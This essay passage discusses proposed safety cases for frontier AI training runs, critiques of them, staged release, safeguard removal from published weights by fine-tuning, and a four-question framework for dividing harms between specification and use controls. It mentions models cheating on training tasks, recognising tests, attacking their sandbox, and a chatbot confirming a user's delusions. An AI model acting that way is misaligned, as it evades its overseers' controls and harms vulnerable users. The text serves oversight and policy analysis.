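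OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, meaning a large training run that rewards a developer's most advanced models for how they perform. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

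Under the proposed guidelines, developers would review training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, and set thresholds for blocking a run if the model recognises too often that it is being tested. They would have versions of the model from the run attack its isolated environment to look for gaps. They would also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity, and an alarm could pause the run automatically. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

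The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the list a good aspirational one and said that fully implementing it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. But he didn't think the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run, and Mowshowitz wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to be able to block one too. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about what the model has learned to do.

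Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had a more basic objection. He thought OpenAI was treating its training as something that must go ahead while it tried to minimise incidents. In his view, a company should train this way only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems, and if that is hard to guarantee, that's the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it were bounded and OpenAI paid for it, but he saw potentially catastrophic damage as very different. His distinction is sensible, though it relies on somebody being able to predict how bad the damage could get.

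People had criticised safety cases before OpenAI's proposal. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking developers to build an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. It also quotes Joshua Clymer, who thinks most of the value of safety cases will come from clearer thinking and worries about problems too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. Writing a case is also a lot of work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes a case with a few dozen small claims instead of three large ones, and a couple of pages of argument on each of nine ways things could go wrong.

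Companies may not take enough time over such work. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its models. After leaving, he wrote that the company was not taking the care he thought necessary as it moved from launch to launch, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He wanted layers of redundancy so that one person's inevitable mistake would not cause a disaster.

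In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, and that these requirements slowed its releases. At the end of that month, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to reliably monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards. A requirement that only one company follows gives that company's rivals an advantage, so the company has a reason to weaken it.

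### What a specification cannot settle

Some requirements are hard to write because people disagree about what the system should do. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone can't resolve the vagueness of terms such as "safe", that the people a system affects have to deliberate about them, and that developers should give those people ways to object. An engineer can train the chatbot to contradict users more or less firmly, but she can't learn from the data how much comfort a grieving widow should give up so that the man with the street lights gets a firmer answer.

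A company that builds an answer to a disputed question into the objective has still made the choice, possibly for millions of people. In their white paper, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues warn against leaving the makers of self-driving cars to work out the right objective for city driving, because that would displace the political arguments through which residents decide what they want from their roads. For disputes like this, the specification can at least record who made the choice and how others can challenge it.

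Unforeseen uses are a different problem. Sileno and colleagues consider design faults unavoidable, because the real environment is always richer than the designer's model of it, and they think people can always use a system for purposes that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. The company gave some of its staff limited use of the model, which then failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Starting with a few users is a control on use, and here it helped complete the specification by giving the designers time to learn what the requirements should have been.

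That approach doesn't work well once a maker has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anybody can then run the model on their own computers and train it further. The maker can't close an account, add a filter or withdraw a faulty version from people who have already downloaded it. It can still decide how the model should behave at release, but other people can undo that work. With only 6,000 examples, Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour well beyond programming, and somebody who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it without the maker's service.

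It would be unreasonable to hold the original maker responsible for everything strangers do to a published model. Somebody who removes a safeguard and offers the result to the public has made a design decision, so it makes sense to treat him as a maker too. But the original maker can foresee that some people will try to remove safeguards, and it can measure before publication how cheaply they could succeed. If a few dollars' worth of training removes a safeguard, the maker shouldn't count on that safeguard when deciding whether to publish.

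### Four questions for dividing the work

Four questions can help decide whether to put a harm in the specification or to leave it mainly to controls on use.

1. **Does the harm recur in ordinary use?** This means use as it actually happens, whatever the terms of use allow. If people who mean no harm keep running into the problem, banning malicious users won't solve it.
2. **Does it follow from the objective?** If a system could score better by doing more of the harm, further training is likely to work against any filter that the maker adds.
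3. **Can the maker see it?** The answer should be yes if the maker could find the harm with a reasonable search, even if it hasn't looked.
4. **Can the user avoid it?** The user has to be able to do so with the information and abilities he really has, and a harm to somebody else doesn't become avoidable because the user could have stopped it.

A harm belongs in the specification if the answers to the four questions are yes, yes, yes and no. The more answers differ from these, the stronger the case for controls on use, but the questions aren't equally important. For example, if each office's spam filter learns separately, the harm recurs in ordinary use but the maker can't easily see it. The specification can then require a tool that helps the offices find the mistakes themselves, such as the weekly list of hidden messages.

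The chatbot can deepen the fears of the man with the street lights in two ways. He may describe his theory and get agreement, or a relative who wants his money may use the chatbot to write messages that frighten him. The two cases have the same victim and much the same harm:

| Question | The chatbot agrees with the man | The relative has it write messages |
|---|---|---|
| Recurs in ordinary use? | Yes, among users with false beliefs | No, it needs somebody who wants to frighten him |
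| Follows from the objective? | Yes, he rates agreement well | Only in the sense that the chatbot learns to help with most requests |
| Can the maker see it? | Yes, with tests and sampled conversations | Sometimes, from a pattern across the account |
| Can the user avoid it? | Hardly, because his illness affects his judgement | Yes, but the victim cannot |

In the first case, the company should change what it rewards, require the chatbot not to confirm delusions, and test every version with users like him. A warning or an account ban would be a poor substitute. In the second case, the company should investigate suspicious accounts and close the relative's if it finds him, and the police may have to deal with the rest. The specification can still require the chatbot to refuse if he explains what the messages are for. If he doesn't, the chatbot may not be able to tell whether a message about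 a neighbour watching from a dark window is meant for a real person or for a novel.
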